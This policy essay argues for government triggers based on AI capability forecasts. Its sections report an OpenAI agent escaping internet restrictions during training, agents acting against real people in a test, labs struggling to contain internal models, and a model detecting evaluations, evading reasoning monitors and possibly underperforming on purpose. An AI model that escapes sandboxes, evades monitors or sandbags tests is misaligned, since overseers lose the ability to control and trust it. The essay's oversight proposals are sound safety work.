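The UK has unusually good indicators because its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release, but it has less power to act on them. AISI's research agenda lists three main ways of having an effect: informing decision-makers, helping to set international standards, and working with developers as an independent technical partner. None of these involves compelling a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so AISI depends largely on companies' cooperation.

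The UK also needs to decide in advance what actions its test results will trigger. The National Cyber Security Centre gave sensible advice after the Zero Energy result, but if a trigger had been in place, hospitals and utilities would already have known what they had to do and by when.

The British government could ask AI developers for their forecasts. Companies that sign the EU code already have to send the AI Office their full frameworks, including the estimated dates, but they have to publish at most a summary. Giving the British government the same estimates would take these companies almost no extra work.

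### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company was responding to an incident during a training run, in which one of its agents got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

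No forecast had given a date for this. Trends in task length can suggest when agents will be able to do such things, but not when an agent will actually do one. There had been warnings in August, though, when AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people during a test and OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. A company could therefore have prepared its response without knowing the date.

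For an incident like this, one confirmed case should be enough to start the response. The response has to be fast because the model has already done something it shouldn't have. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also removed live internet access from frontier training, and requires a review before staff can use a new model and another before its release.

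The rule should also specify what a company must show before it restarts. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

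If the usual trends are a guide, OpenAI lost little progress by pausing. With a four-month doubling time, task length grows by only about 6% in 11 days. OpenAI nevertheless said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, and later reports about its internal models give reason to doubt it.

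### Models the public hasn't seen

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that both have had trouble containing or controlling such models in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

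An indicator based on public models would understate AI capability if companies had stronger models internally. If the best internal model were a year ahead and the length of tasks models could handle doubled every four months, that model could handle tasks eight times as long as the best public model could. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, public scores could level off while capability kept growing. Officials might then conclude that progress had slowed at a time when they most needed to act.

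Some rules already cover unreleased models. The EU code has companies estimate when they will have a model above the next risk tier, whether or not they plan to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and the AI Act, covers internal models in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

Governments would learn more if companies confidentially reported their best internal model's score on an agreed test every three months. RAND also suggests standard measures of research automation, such as how many experiments agents run, how long these last, how often they go wrong and how much of the code agents write. It notes that companies may be reluctant to share such figures if others don't, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation. Requiring every leading developer to report would remove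 part of that problem. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can study internal data in detail, despite the redactions.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a tester with full access may get a misleading result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

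A model can recognise a test without deliberately underperforming. But deliberate underperformance would delay a trigger, and the EU code counts it as a form of deception. If a model that could complete 16-hour tasks showed only an eight-hour ability, officials would get the warning one doubling time late, or four months at the rate used above. A genuine success would still be good evidence of ability. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

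The code gives independent evaluators some of the access they need to investigate whether a model is deliberately underperforming. For the most capable released models, companies generally have to let evaluators see the model's written reasoning, where available, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Extending these rights to internal models would let evaluators check for deliberate underperformance before a company relies on a model for its own research.

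Records of ordinary use would provide another check. In July, the AI Office and the code's signatories discussed using information about how models behave in the real world to complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. If a model regularly completes harder tasks for customers or staff than for evaluators, officials should lower the trigger level until somebody can explain the difference.
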